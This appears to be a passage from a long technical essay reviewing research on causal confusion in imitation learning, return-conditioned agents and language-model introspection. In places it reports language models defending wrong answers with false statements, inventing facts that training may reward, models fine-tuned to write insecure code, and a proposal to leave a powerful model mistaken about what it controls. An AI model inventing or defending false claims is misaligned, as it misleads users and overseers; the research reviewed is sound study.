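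The trial did not test the OVISS policy, which adjusts the timing to each patient. But the trial's two thresholds differed by more than the OVISS recommendation differs from ordinary practice. If starting earlier accounted for the lives saved in the OVISS projection, the trial should probably have shown some benefit, unless doctors often departed from the assigned rule.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared another system's advice with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. The advice was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions to make. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, though always following the recommendations would have been right only 31.8% of the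 time. Physicians can apparently use flawed advice if they are free to reject it.

The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that these programs assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". It recommends treating most of their output as hypotheses to test. That seems right, since the vasopressin trial shows such hypotheses can be tested.

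### The prize-or-frog problem

The sepsis programs tried to improve on the people in the record. Confounding can also mislead a program that only imitates such people, even though it never estimates which act is best. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small game.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from a record of many such games. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

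The model learns from this record that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. Both are true, and the model predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is.

Now the model plays the game by doing what it predicts the expert would do. It has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. After choosing box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert always found the prize when opening box 1. It would be equally certain after choosing box 2, but it actually finds a frog half the time.

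Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model treats an action it generated itself as evidence about a hidden fact. The expert's choice was good evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused that choice, but the model's choice came from a random draw unrelated to the prize.

With the do() notation, the correct prediction follows from back-door adjustment over the two possible locations:

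P(prize | box 1) = 1 × P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2 | expert opens 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × P(prize in 1) + 0 × P(prize in 2) = 1/2

More generally, let θ (theta) be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model sees afterwards. The model can update its beliefs about θ in two ways:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

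The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all values of θ turns the results into probabilities. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which is how likely the expert would be to take action a if θ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, but if the model acted without knowing θ, including it would wrongly treat the model's action as evidence about θ. Both formulas keep the last factor, so the model can still learn from the results of its actions.

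### How a bad choice confirms itself

In the prize-or-frog game, the first frog would expose the mistake, because the model had ruled out getting one. If the expert sometimes errs and results depend partly on luck, the delusion can last much longer.

Ortega and colleagues built a game with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that does not know which machine is best imitates the expert for twenty rounds.

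Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 first. Before playing, it gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Its belief about machine 3 then depends on the result and on the formula it uses:

| Result of the first play | Belief that machine 3 is best, using P(θ \| a, o) | Belief that machine 3 is best, using P(θ \| do(a), o) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Pays nothing | 33.3% | 7.7% |

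With the first formula, the model assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best after the expert plays it, even if the play loses. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best, so the play multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3 over any other machine by six, while the loss only divides them by three. Every further play of machine 3 at least doubles those odds, so no run of losses on a machine could lower the probability that the model assigns to it.

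Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs for each method. With the first formula, the model settled on the best machine in one run and mostly on a wrong one in the other two. With the second formula, the model tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains these results.

The second method is a form of Thompson sampling, which the casino experiments also used. Here, an agent arrives at it by imitating an expert while treating its own past actions as interventions.

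### Teaching a model to discount its own actions

A neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence does not contain separate factors such as P(a | θ), so nobody can simply delete one. Ortega and colleagues propose to change the training instead, with what they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The trainer picks a hidden fact, such as the location of the prize, and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
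2. The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws an action from its own prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point. The model's penalty is −log P(expert's action), which is larger the less probability it gave to that action. It pays no penalty for the action it took.
4. The model predicts what it will see next, and the actual result determines a second penalty (factual teaching).
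5. The model's own action and the result go into its memory, and the next round begins.

In the records, the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there. In this training, the model opens box 1 equally often wherever the prize is, so its choice carries no information about where the prize is, and it learns to predict a prize half the time. If the game has a second round, the expert will say "box 2" after the model finds a frog in box 1, and the model learns to switch. The training breaks the link between the hidden fact and the choice, as a coin toss does when it assigns treatments in a trial.

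DAgger, an older method, also uses an expert's advice on what to do in situations the learner has reached. It was meant for learners whose small errors lead them into unfamiliar situations. That problem shrinks as the learner improves, but self-delusion persists even if the learner predicts the expert perfectly.

The remedy needs an expert who can answer during training, so a fixed record is not enough. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recorded game and the model chooses box 2. The trainer cannot tell from the record what the model would have found, and cannot continue with another game in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. Adding more games does not help. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from records alone as an open problem that would require assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

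Self-delusion matters less if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact θ. In driving, for example, the view of the road may contain nearly everything that influenced the expert's choices. Once the observations determine θ, the two formulas give the same predictions, just as smoking gave no further evidence of the lesion once the smoker had noticed a craving.

### Cheeseburgers and invented authors

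Language models learn from text by people who often knew things they left out. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary conversation in a fast-food restaurant. A customer asks an AI what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu is tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI says cheeseburgers, and the exchange repeats.

The model has not seen the menu, so its first answer is a guess. But in human text, a person who states what is on a menu has usually read it. Once the guess is part of the conversation, the model treats it as if it came from someone who had read the menu. The customer's correction is real evidence, but the model weighs it against its own earlier statements, and there are more of these each time it repeats the guess.

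A model would invent an author in the same way. Suppose someone asks who wrote an obscure novel, and the model assigns a 10% probability to the most plausible name, then writes it. If people who name an obscure novel's author are right 95% of the time, a model that treats its own answer like theirs will continue as if the name were 95% certain, and may add a birthplace and a list of other books. The correct probability is still 10%, because writing the name did not make it more likely to be right. Most people who did not know the author never wrote about the novel, so the training text contains few examples of someone admitting ignorance.

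Ortega and colleagues support their account with mathematics and the slot-machine runs. They did not test language models, but some later evidence from such models fits the account. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number was prime. The models often gave a wrong answer straight away and then justified it with false statements, such as an incorrect factorisation. When shown these statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had therefore often defended their first answer with claims they could recognise as false.

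This shows that a model's early answer can lead it into further errors, but self-delusion is only one explanation. People who have given an answer usually defend it, so a model could be copying that habit without becoming more confident in the answer. Telling the two apart would require comparing how a model's estimate of a hidden fact changes when it makes a statement itself and when someone else makes the same statement. We therefore don't know how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from self-delusion. Training on model-written text would make any such error worse, because models' guesses would appear in the training data as human knowledge.

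### When extra information makes an imitator worse

The imitator in the prize-or-frog game fails because it knows less than the expert, but imitators can also fail because they have too much information. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues called this problem causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's choice for the reason behind it.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) retells the example of a program that learns to drive from video recorded inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers brake for red lights and pedestrians, but braking usually lasts for many frames of video, so the dashboard light predicts very well whether the driver will be braking in the next frame. The program learns to brake when the dashboard light is on. When it drives by itself and approaches a red traffic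 light, the dashboard light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the program does not brake. If someone had covered the dashboard in the video, the program would have had to learn about traffic lights.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to what an imitator sees. The previous action predicts the next one well, so an imitator can score well on the recorded games by repeating the previous action, but then play badly. To fix this, they trained policies that each rely on a different subset of the inputs, and found the right subset by asking an expert a few questions or by letting the policies act.

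Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the test on 15 Atari games, with 1,160 minutes of recorded human play. They trained ordinary imitators on the plain images and on images with an indicator of the previous action. The indicator lowered the average score in all 15 games, though in a few of them only slightly:

| Game | Score on plain images | Score with the previous action shown |
|---|---|---|
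| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 |
| Phoenix | 2,898 | 1,638 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 |

Across the 15 games, the mean drop was about 30%. No information was missing from the second set of images, so the imitators could have ignored the indicator and played as well as before, but nothing in the training rewarded them for doing so.

Their own remedy uses an eye tracker to record where people look as they play, on the assumption that they look at what matters for their decisions. Training penalizes the network when the parts of the image that most strongly activate it differ from the parts the player looked at. After training, the network runs without an eye tracker. In effect, gaze partly records the player's reasons, which ordinary demonstrations leave out.

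When the previous action was shown on screen, this method raised scores by an average of 27% over ordinary imitation, and by 33% when combined with an earlier gaze-based method. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained imitator still scored lower than an ordinary imitator trained without the indicator. In a driving simulator, the method improved driving scores by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

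Players also glance at things that don't matter. Gaze reveals little about confusion over time, such as when a program works out the previous action from a series of frames and repeats it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave that problem to other methods.

Shao studies a harder case, in which the expert sees some of the hidden facts, while other hidden facts disturb both the expert's actions and what happens next. An imitator should use the history of the episode to infer what the expert knew, without picking up the correlations that the disturbances create. Shao puts this problem in the same mathematical form as estimation with instrumental variables, and derives limits on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert. The method did better than earlier ones in tests on ticket pricing and simulated robots. The limits depend on assumptions about the hidden disturbances, much as the cigarette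 prices were useful only because they were unrelated to the lesion.

### Spurious patterns in an agent's memory

Many agents built on language models now keep a memory of their own past tasks and look up relevant entries before acting. The memory records what an agent did, but not everything that led to it. An agent can safely learn from its own trials only if it takes the causes of its actions into account, so such a memory can mislead it much as other people's records would.

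*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests this for three sources of spurious correlation: a recorded common cause, an unrecorded common cause, and selection of the kind that linked music with mathematics at the imaginary school. In one example, when an agent doing household chores has to heat something, it retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, even if the task doesn't involve heating.

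The tests covered four memory systems, three language models and four kinds of task. Memory generally made agents better at ordinary tasks but also more likely to follow spurious patterns. For example, the model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded at household tasks 52% of the time without memory and 86% with the memory system AriGraph. On tasks designed to expose reliance on an unrecorded common cause, the same model followed the spurious pattern 7% of the time without memory and 77% with AriGraph. Memory systems retrieve entries that resemble the present situation, and misleading entries can resemble it as closely as useful ones.

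One bad retrieval could also make later decisions less accurate, sometimes for several steps. The agent stores its actions, so an action based on a spurious pattern becomes a new example of that pattern. The agent could collect some counterexamples by occasionally trying other actions, but it has no reason to if it always follows its memory.

The proposed repair, CAMEL, works without retraining the language model. When the agent stores an entry, CAMEL removes the part of the entry's numerical representation that reflects only the shared context, such as the type of task. When the agent looks something up, CAMEL slightly alters the representations and demotes entries whose relevance depends on such context. It reduced reliance on all three kinds of spurious pattern without worsening ordinary performance. An unrecorded common cause remains the hardest case for a memory system, because nothing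 in the stored entries would identify it.

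## Agents that imitate successful outcomes

An imitator copies the mistakes in its record along with the successes. One remedy is to imitate what people did in the records that ended well. The best-known program of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. From a fixed record of situations, acts and rewards, it learns to predict each act from the situation and the return, which is the total reward from that point on.

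*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how such a program runs. The user sets a high target return, and the program predicts which action a record with that return would contain, then takes that action. It then lowers the target by the reward it received and repeats. A small, ordinary network trained the same way does about as well on most simulated-robot tasks, so conditioning on the return seems to matter more than the type of network.

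### How luck gets the credit

By Bayes' rule, the program's policy is:

P(act | state, return) = P(act | state) × P(return | state, act) / P(return | state)

The first factor on the right-hand side is how often people in the record chose the act in that state. The second is how often the act led to the requested return. Neither depends on how badly the act turned out when it did not.

Suppose a safe act always yields 1, while a gamble yields 5 or −15 depending on a fair coin toss, an average of −5. In 1,000 records, 500 players chose the safe act, 250 gambled and won, and 250 gambled and lost.

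| Records the agent imitates | Share that are gambles | Agent's average return |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | −2 |
| Return of 5 | 100% | −5 |
| Return of 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Return of 1 or more | 33% | −1 |

Every record with a return of 5 is a gamble, so an agent asked for 5 always gambles and does worse than the players it learned from. The agent's choice cannot affect the coin, which landed well in half of all the gambles but in every record with a return of 5. Choosing records by their outcome creates a correlation between gambling and the coin landing well, much as the school's admissions rule created one between music and mathematics.

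EDT and CDT agents both avoid this mistake. They compare the average return of each act, −5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe act, and choose the safe one. The return-conditioned agent instead selects acts according to how likely each act is given the return.

The method can also pick up a correlation produced by a common cause. In the lesion world, 860 of the 1,000 people stayed free of cancer, and 73% of those had abstained, compared with 68% of the whole population. An agent that imitated them would smoke less without lowering its risk of cancer.

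Asking for a return of 1 works in this example, but the user has to know that 1 is the most anyone can reliably get. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, add a second gamble that pays 1 or −6. If the players choose equally among the three acts, a third of the records with a return of 1 come from this gamble, and an agent asked for 1 averages −0.17, however many records it learns from.

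### Separating luck from control

Researchers had mostly tested these agents on simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little part and a series of acts that worked once will work again. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if learning that someone reached it would tell us nothing about the environment's luck:

P(next state | history, act) = P(next state | history, act, goal reached)

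In the gamble, the left side is 1/2 for a winning coin and the right side is 1. The condition is also sufficient, given unlimited data and a perfect learner that remembers the whole history.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each record's return with one that meets the condition:

1. A network sorts the records into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help predict the players' acts, and penalises it for clusters that help a second network predict what the environment does next.
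2. ESPER calculates the average return in each cluster.
3. The agent learns to predict acts from the situation and this average.

In the gamble, a cluster may contain all the gambles but not only the winning ones, because a cluster of only wins would reveal how the coin landed. Gambles are therefore labelled −5, and an agent asked for 1 takes the safe act.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the game with two gambles and on two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it failed to use the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the recorded games came from a strong player and half from one that kept playing in that column, which wins if the opponent does not block. In a short version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent won by making a 128 tile. The table gives average scores, with a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning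 is an established offline method that estimates the value of each act cautiously.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 may be an error. Elsewhere in the paper, the return-conditioned agent gets at most 0.2 in Connect Four, and a version with a simpler network gets 0.24. In the game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000, while ESPER kept improving with more data. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and how the clusters happen to form.

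Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, put the same idea into a different form. Their agent conditions on z, a learned summary of how the rest of the record went. The summary may contain information about the player's later acts, but given the history and the current act, it must contain none about the next reward or state:

MI(reward; z | history, act) = 0 and MI(next state; z | history, act) = 0

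Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Before acting, the agent draws many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent then gets the average return it predicts if the record reflects the real environment and the networks learn without error.

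One test of Dichotomy of Control uses two slot machines. When p = 0.1, the good machine pays out 90% of the time but accounts for only 10% of the recorded plays. The bad machine pays out 10% of the time and accounts for 90% of the plays. Wins on each machine therefore make up 9% of all plays, so an agent that imitates only the winning plays uses both machines equally and wins half the time. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result for every value of p from 0.1 to 0.5.

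The experiments also included a game on slippery ice and several simulated robots with random disturbances. In the ice game, all the methods did about equally well when the recorded play was good. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on the robots, with larger gains on the harder ones.

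### How much imitating success can improve

The slot machine agent was not misled by luck in the way the gambler was. It improved on the record, from winning 18% of the time to 50%, but the players' habits held it back. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this is the typical failure when a record simply either succeeds or fails. For a single choice, the improvement is:

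(new success rate − old success rate) / old success rate = variance of the acts' success rates / (old success rate)²

The variance weights each act by how often the players chose it. For the slot machines, the right side of the formula is 0.0576/0.0324, or 1.78, so the success rate rises by 178%, from 18% to 50%. If two acts succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and players choose them equally often, the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. In longer tasks, the formula gives a minimum improvement, so imitating successes exactly never makes an agent worse.

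The gambling agent got worse because "a return of 5" is a poor definition of success. Russo preserves the real objective by rescaling returns to run from 0 to 1 and labeling each record a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gamble, −15 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.8 and 5 becomes 1. The safe act then succeeds 80% of the time and the gamble 50%. An agent that imitates the successes gambles 38% of the time and averages −1.3, compared with −2 for the original players.

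Counting every return of 1 or more as a success gave a slightly better result, −1. Russo finds the same pattern with 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the rest pay 0.5 on average but vary widely. Raising the threshold for success at first selects the reliable machine, but raising it beyond a certain point selects the volatile ones.

Two other recent papers address different weaknesses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, help agents combine good parts of different records by asking, at each step, for the best return the data show is possible from there. In the gamble that return is 5, so this method does not by itself deal with luck. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that existing agents often missed the return users asked for, and that with one simulated robot the request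 made almost no difference. They penalise an agent in training if a higher request leads it to an act with a lower estimated average return. This should also help with luck, since the estimate averages over good and bad results, but they mainly tested control.

Researchers have also tried to directly separate the part of a return that an agent caused from the part it did not. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) does this by treating chance events as the moves of an imaginary second agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests this kind of separation with a choice between a coin toss that gives a reward almost immediately and a task where the last of 100 acts determines the reward. The task is worth twice as much as the coin toss if the agent gets the last act right, but agents trained with methods that cannot trace a reward back over so many steps choose the coin toss.

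### The three-card game

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an error that can arise without any hidden fact. A player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so the best strategy is to play diamonds every round. Any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

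A model learns from players who choose at random. Of every 80 games, 40 start with hearts, and 20 of those win. The other 40 start with diamonds, and only the 10 that continue with two more diamonds win. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with hearts, so a model that imitates the winners also starts with hearts two-thirds of the time.

For the random players, hearts was the better first card, with a 50% chance of winning against 25% for diamonds. But once the model has played diamonds, it always plays two more, because every successful player who started with diamonds did so. Its own chance of winning after diamonds is therefore 100%, yet it chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two.

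Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its current move by predicting how players in the record would continue, but it will continue differently. Unlike the gambler, which acted as if a coin it could not control would land as desired, this model treats its own later choices as if they were outside its control. It therefore tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. The problem can be severe if a few experts and many poor players in the record open the same way, because the opening is then mostly evidence of a poor player.

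### Retraining on the model's own games

Suppose the model plays many games, keeps the ones it won and learns to imitate those. It now wins every time it starts with diamonds and half the time it starts with hearts, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with diamonds.

| Player | Starts with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on their wins | 33% | 66.7% |
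| Retrained once | 50% | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 67% | 83.3% |
| Retrained three times | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove a general version. With π₀ for the original policy, and πₖ for the policy after k rounds of imitating successes, a single choice gives:

πₖ(act) ∝ π₀(act) × P(success | act)ᵏ

As k grows, the acts with the highest chance of success crowd out the rest. In a longer task, the final act becomes optimal first. The model's record then shows the true worth of the act before it, so that act becomes optimal next, and so on back to the start. In the limit, the policy is optimal and its incoherence, measured by how far the policy changes when conditioned on success, disappears.

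The proof assumes a finite task with a fixed number of steps and a reward of 0 or 1 that comes only at the end. The original policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state. The model must also learn each new policy exactly, which no real network does.

The reward assumption matters because retraining can only make the agent better at achieving whatever counts as success. If success means a return of 5, an agent that starts by gambling will gamble forever. Under Russo's definition of success, the odds in favour of the safe act are multiplied by 1.6 each round, and after ten rounds the agent gambles less than 1% of the time.

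It also matters that the model has one goal. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that practise many goals and learn from each attempt how to reach whatever result it produced. It shows that such agents can fail to converge on the best policy when outcomes depend partly on chance.

The game with two gambles illustrates why. Suppose the agent practises equally often with targets of 1 and −6. With a target of −6, it always takes the second gamble, but half the time it gets 1, and each of these results becomes an example of how to get 1. When asked for 1, it takes the second gamble a third of the time at first, then half the time, then three-fifths, and eventually almost always. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues,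 2025) proves that these methods do find optimal policies in environments without chance and that, under some further conditions, the policies stay close to optimal when chance plays only a small part.

Retraining the model on records of its own games removes self-delusion (the model's error in the prize-or-frog game) more directly. The model acts without knowing the hidden fact, so its acts in these records are no longer evidence about that fact. One round of retraining is enough, given sufficient data, and unlike counterfactual teaching it needs no expert. But the results must come from the real environment, with a new hidden fact drawn for each game.

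### Padlocks and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both predictions on small transformers. In the first experiment, the model had to open a padlock with 15 switches by flipping one at a time. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, while the last five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so their last flip always opened the lock. The model learned to predict that its own last flip would open the lock too, even though it was guessing.

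Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.386 to 0.177, but barely changed how often it found the code, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play found the code 0.05% of the time. The model had learned most of what it needed to play from the expert records, and retraining mainly corrected its overconfident predictions.

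In the second experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They then asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Model asked to win | Score when playing first | Score when playing second | Incoherence when playing first |
|---|---|---|---|
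| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 |
| Retrained once | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 |
| Retrained twice | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round. They rose even for games in which the model played second, although it always played first in the retraining games. Incoherence fell and then rose above its starting value. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it means the experiment supports the claim about performance better than the explanation for it.

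### Reward-based fine-tuning of language models

Developers routinely train language models on their own successful outputs, for example by having them generate many answers to a problem and imitate the correct ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests that training on human preferences can be read as conditioning on preferred outcomes. Russo shows an exact link between imitating successes and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. If a model generates new attempts after each small step towards imitating its successes, each step moves it in the direction that raises its success rate fastest.

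Douglas and colleagues therefore suggest that reward-based fine-tuning improves language models partly by removing incoherence and self-delusion. A model trained only on human text would choose its next step as if an average writer might finish the task, while a fine-tuned model would have learned from how well it finishes tasks itself. This is plausible, but they did not test it on language models. The argument about self-delusion also requires feedback that depends on the facts. If a model invents an author for a novel and the person scoring the answer cannot check it, training may reward the invention.

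They also consider leaving these errors in place on purpose, so that a powerful model is mistaken about what it controls or which long plans it could carry out.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trains small language models from scratch on puzzle games where the best decision is known exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between options as the players in their training data had. Rewarding them for outcomes made them more decisive and moved them towards the best policy, so they switched more often where switching helped and less often where it did not. But this improvement depended on how many successes the model could expect to produce during training. Training had an even chance of working in a run with about 35 expected groups of successful attempts. The proof by Douglas and colleagues requires only that the chance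 of success be above zero, but a real model cannot learn from a success it never samples.

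## What language models know about their own choices

An agent that has learned from its own successes can choose well without knowing what motivates its choices. The tickle defence requires that knowledge, and Demski's imaginary robots lacked it. Language models can at least answer questions about themselves, and researchers can check the answers.

A model may predict its own choice correctly from general knowledge, for example by predicting that it will choose the cautious option because most models do. Good experiments therefore compare its predictions with those of another predictor that has the same outside information. For the tickle defence, the source of the knowledge does not matter in itself, since a smoker could infer a craving from cigarette receipts. But a model that relies only on what is typical of models will miss its own peculiarities, and a hidden cause may act through those.

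### Predicting their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might be given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately to see what the model wrote.

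At first, models predicted their own answers about as accurately as someone who always guessed their most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further, on 30,000 facts about the models' own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompts that were not in the training. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

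| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. With more training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so the gap remained.

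Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, with no questions about how it would now behave. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself. The researchers suspect that a model internally works out what it would write and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write.

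*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions the comparison between models because two models trained on different data may differ in ways that give each an advantage at predicting itself, even without introspection. Binder's models also needed special training before they showed much self-knowledge.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested ten models without such training. When models had to name one of the first ten words of a reply they had not yet written, accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across all tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, although the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.021).

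Ahmed argues for taking one box on the grounds that people who know what they want may still not know where their deliberation will lead. One of the researchers' tests bears directly on this argument. They gave each model ethical dilemmas with two options, recorded its choice after long reasoning, and then asked it to predict that choice without reasoning. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its considered choices than the choices it made without reasoning were.

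Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their eventual decisions. But asking a model to predict its considered choice may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model fits this explanation, because the model spread its attention over more of the text when it was predicting. In either case, the model had some information about what it would decide after deliberating.

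### Noticing a planted thought

Predicting a word shows that a model can anticipate its output, but a craving is an internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) induced internal states in Anthropic's Claude models to test whether the models could report them. Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers inside its network as it processes text) for a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might do this, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

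With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected thought about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models never reported one. The model had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words. Injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection.

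In another test, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into its internal state just before the forced word, the model said it had meant to say it. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal state to judge whether an output was its own. That judgment can be wrong, since the model hadn't chosen the word in either case.

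Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the detection test just by noticing that something is odd. They repeated the test on models with public weights, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's activations. They also added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections, but they often reported an injected thought when the obsession came from the prompt too. The models still failed to tell the two apart when they had the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text.

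Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the models' activations represented the true and false answers. Strengthening one of them changed the model's final answer in 67% to 85% of cases, so the measured strength did affect the model's choices. The models then learned from examples to say whether an answer's internal strength was low, medium or high, and were right 42% to 54% of the time.

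That beats the 33% expected from guessing among three options. But Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and the classifiers did at least as well in nearly every comparison. The models may therefore have relied on something like how familiar the names were. This does not prove that the models lack access to their own states, and Singh and colleagues do not claim it does.

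For Singh and colleagues, introspection requires the model to represent its own state as a state. The tickle defence requires less, because an agent that reliably reports its craving has the information it needs, whatever mechanism produces the report. But the agent has to know which inclination it has, so a vague sense that something is unusual would not help.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Eells's version of the defence requires agents to know their own beliefs and desires. The closest experiments to this train a preference into a model and then ask the model about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed particular behaviours, such as writing insecure computer code, without naming them. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, the models could then describe what they did,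 in statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

Singh and colleagues describe a more precise experiment from 2025, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models reported these weights accurately, and the controls made it unlikely that they had inferred them from the question. The models may have relied on stored knowledge rather than observing the decision as it happened. Stored knowledge of a desire would be just as useful to a smoker, as long as it is updated when the desire changes.

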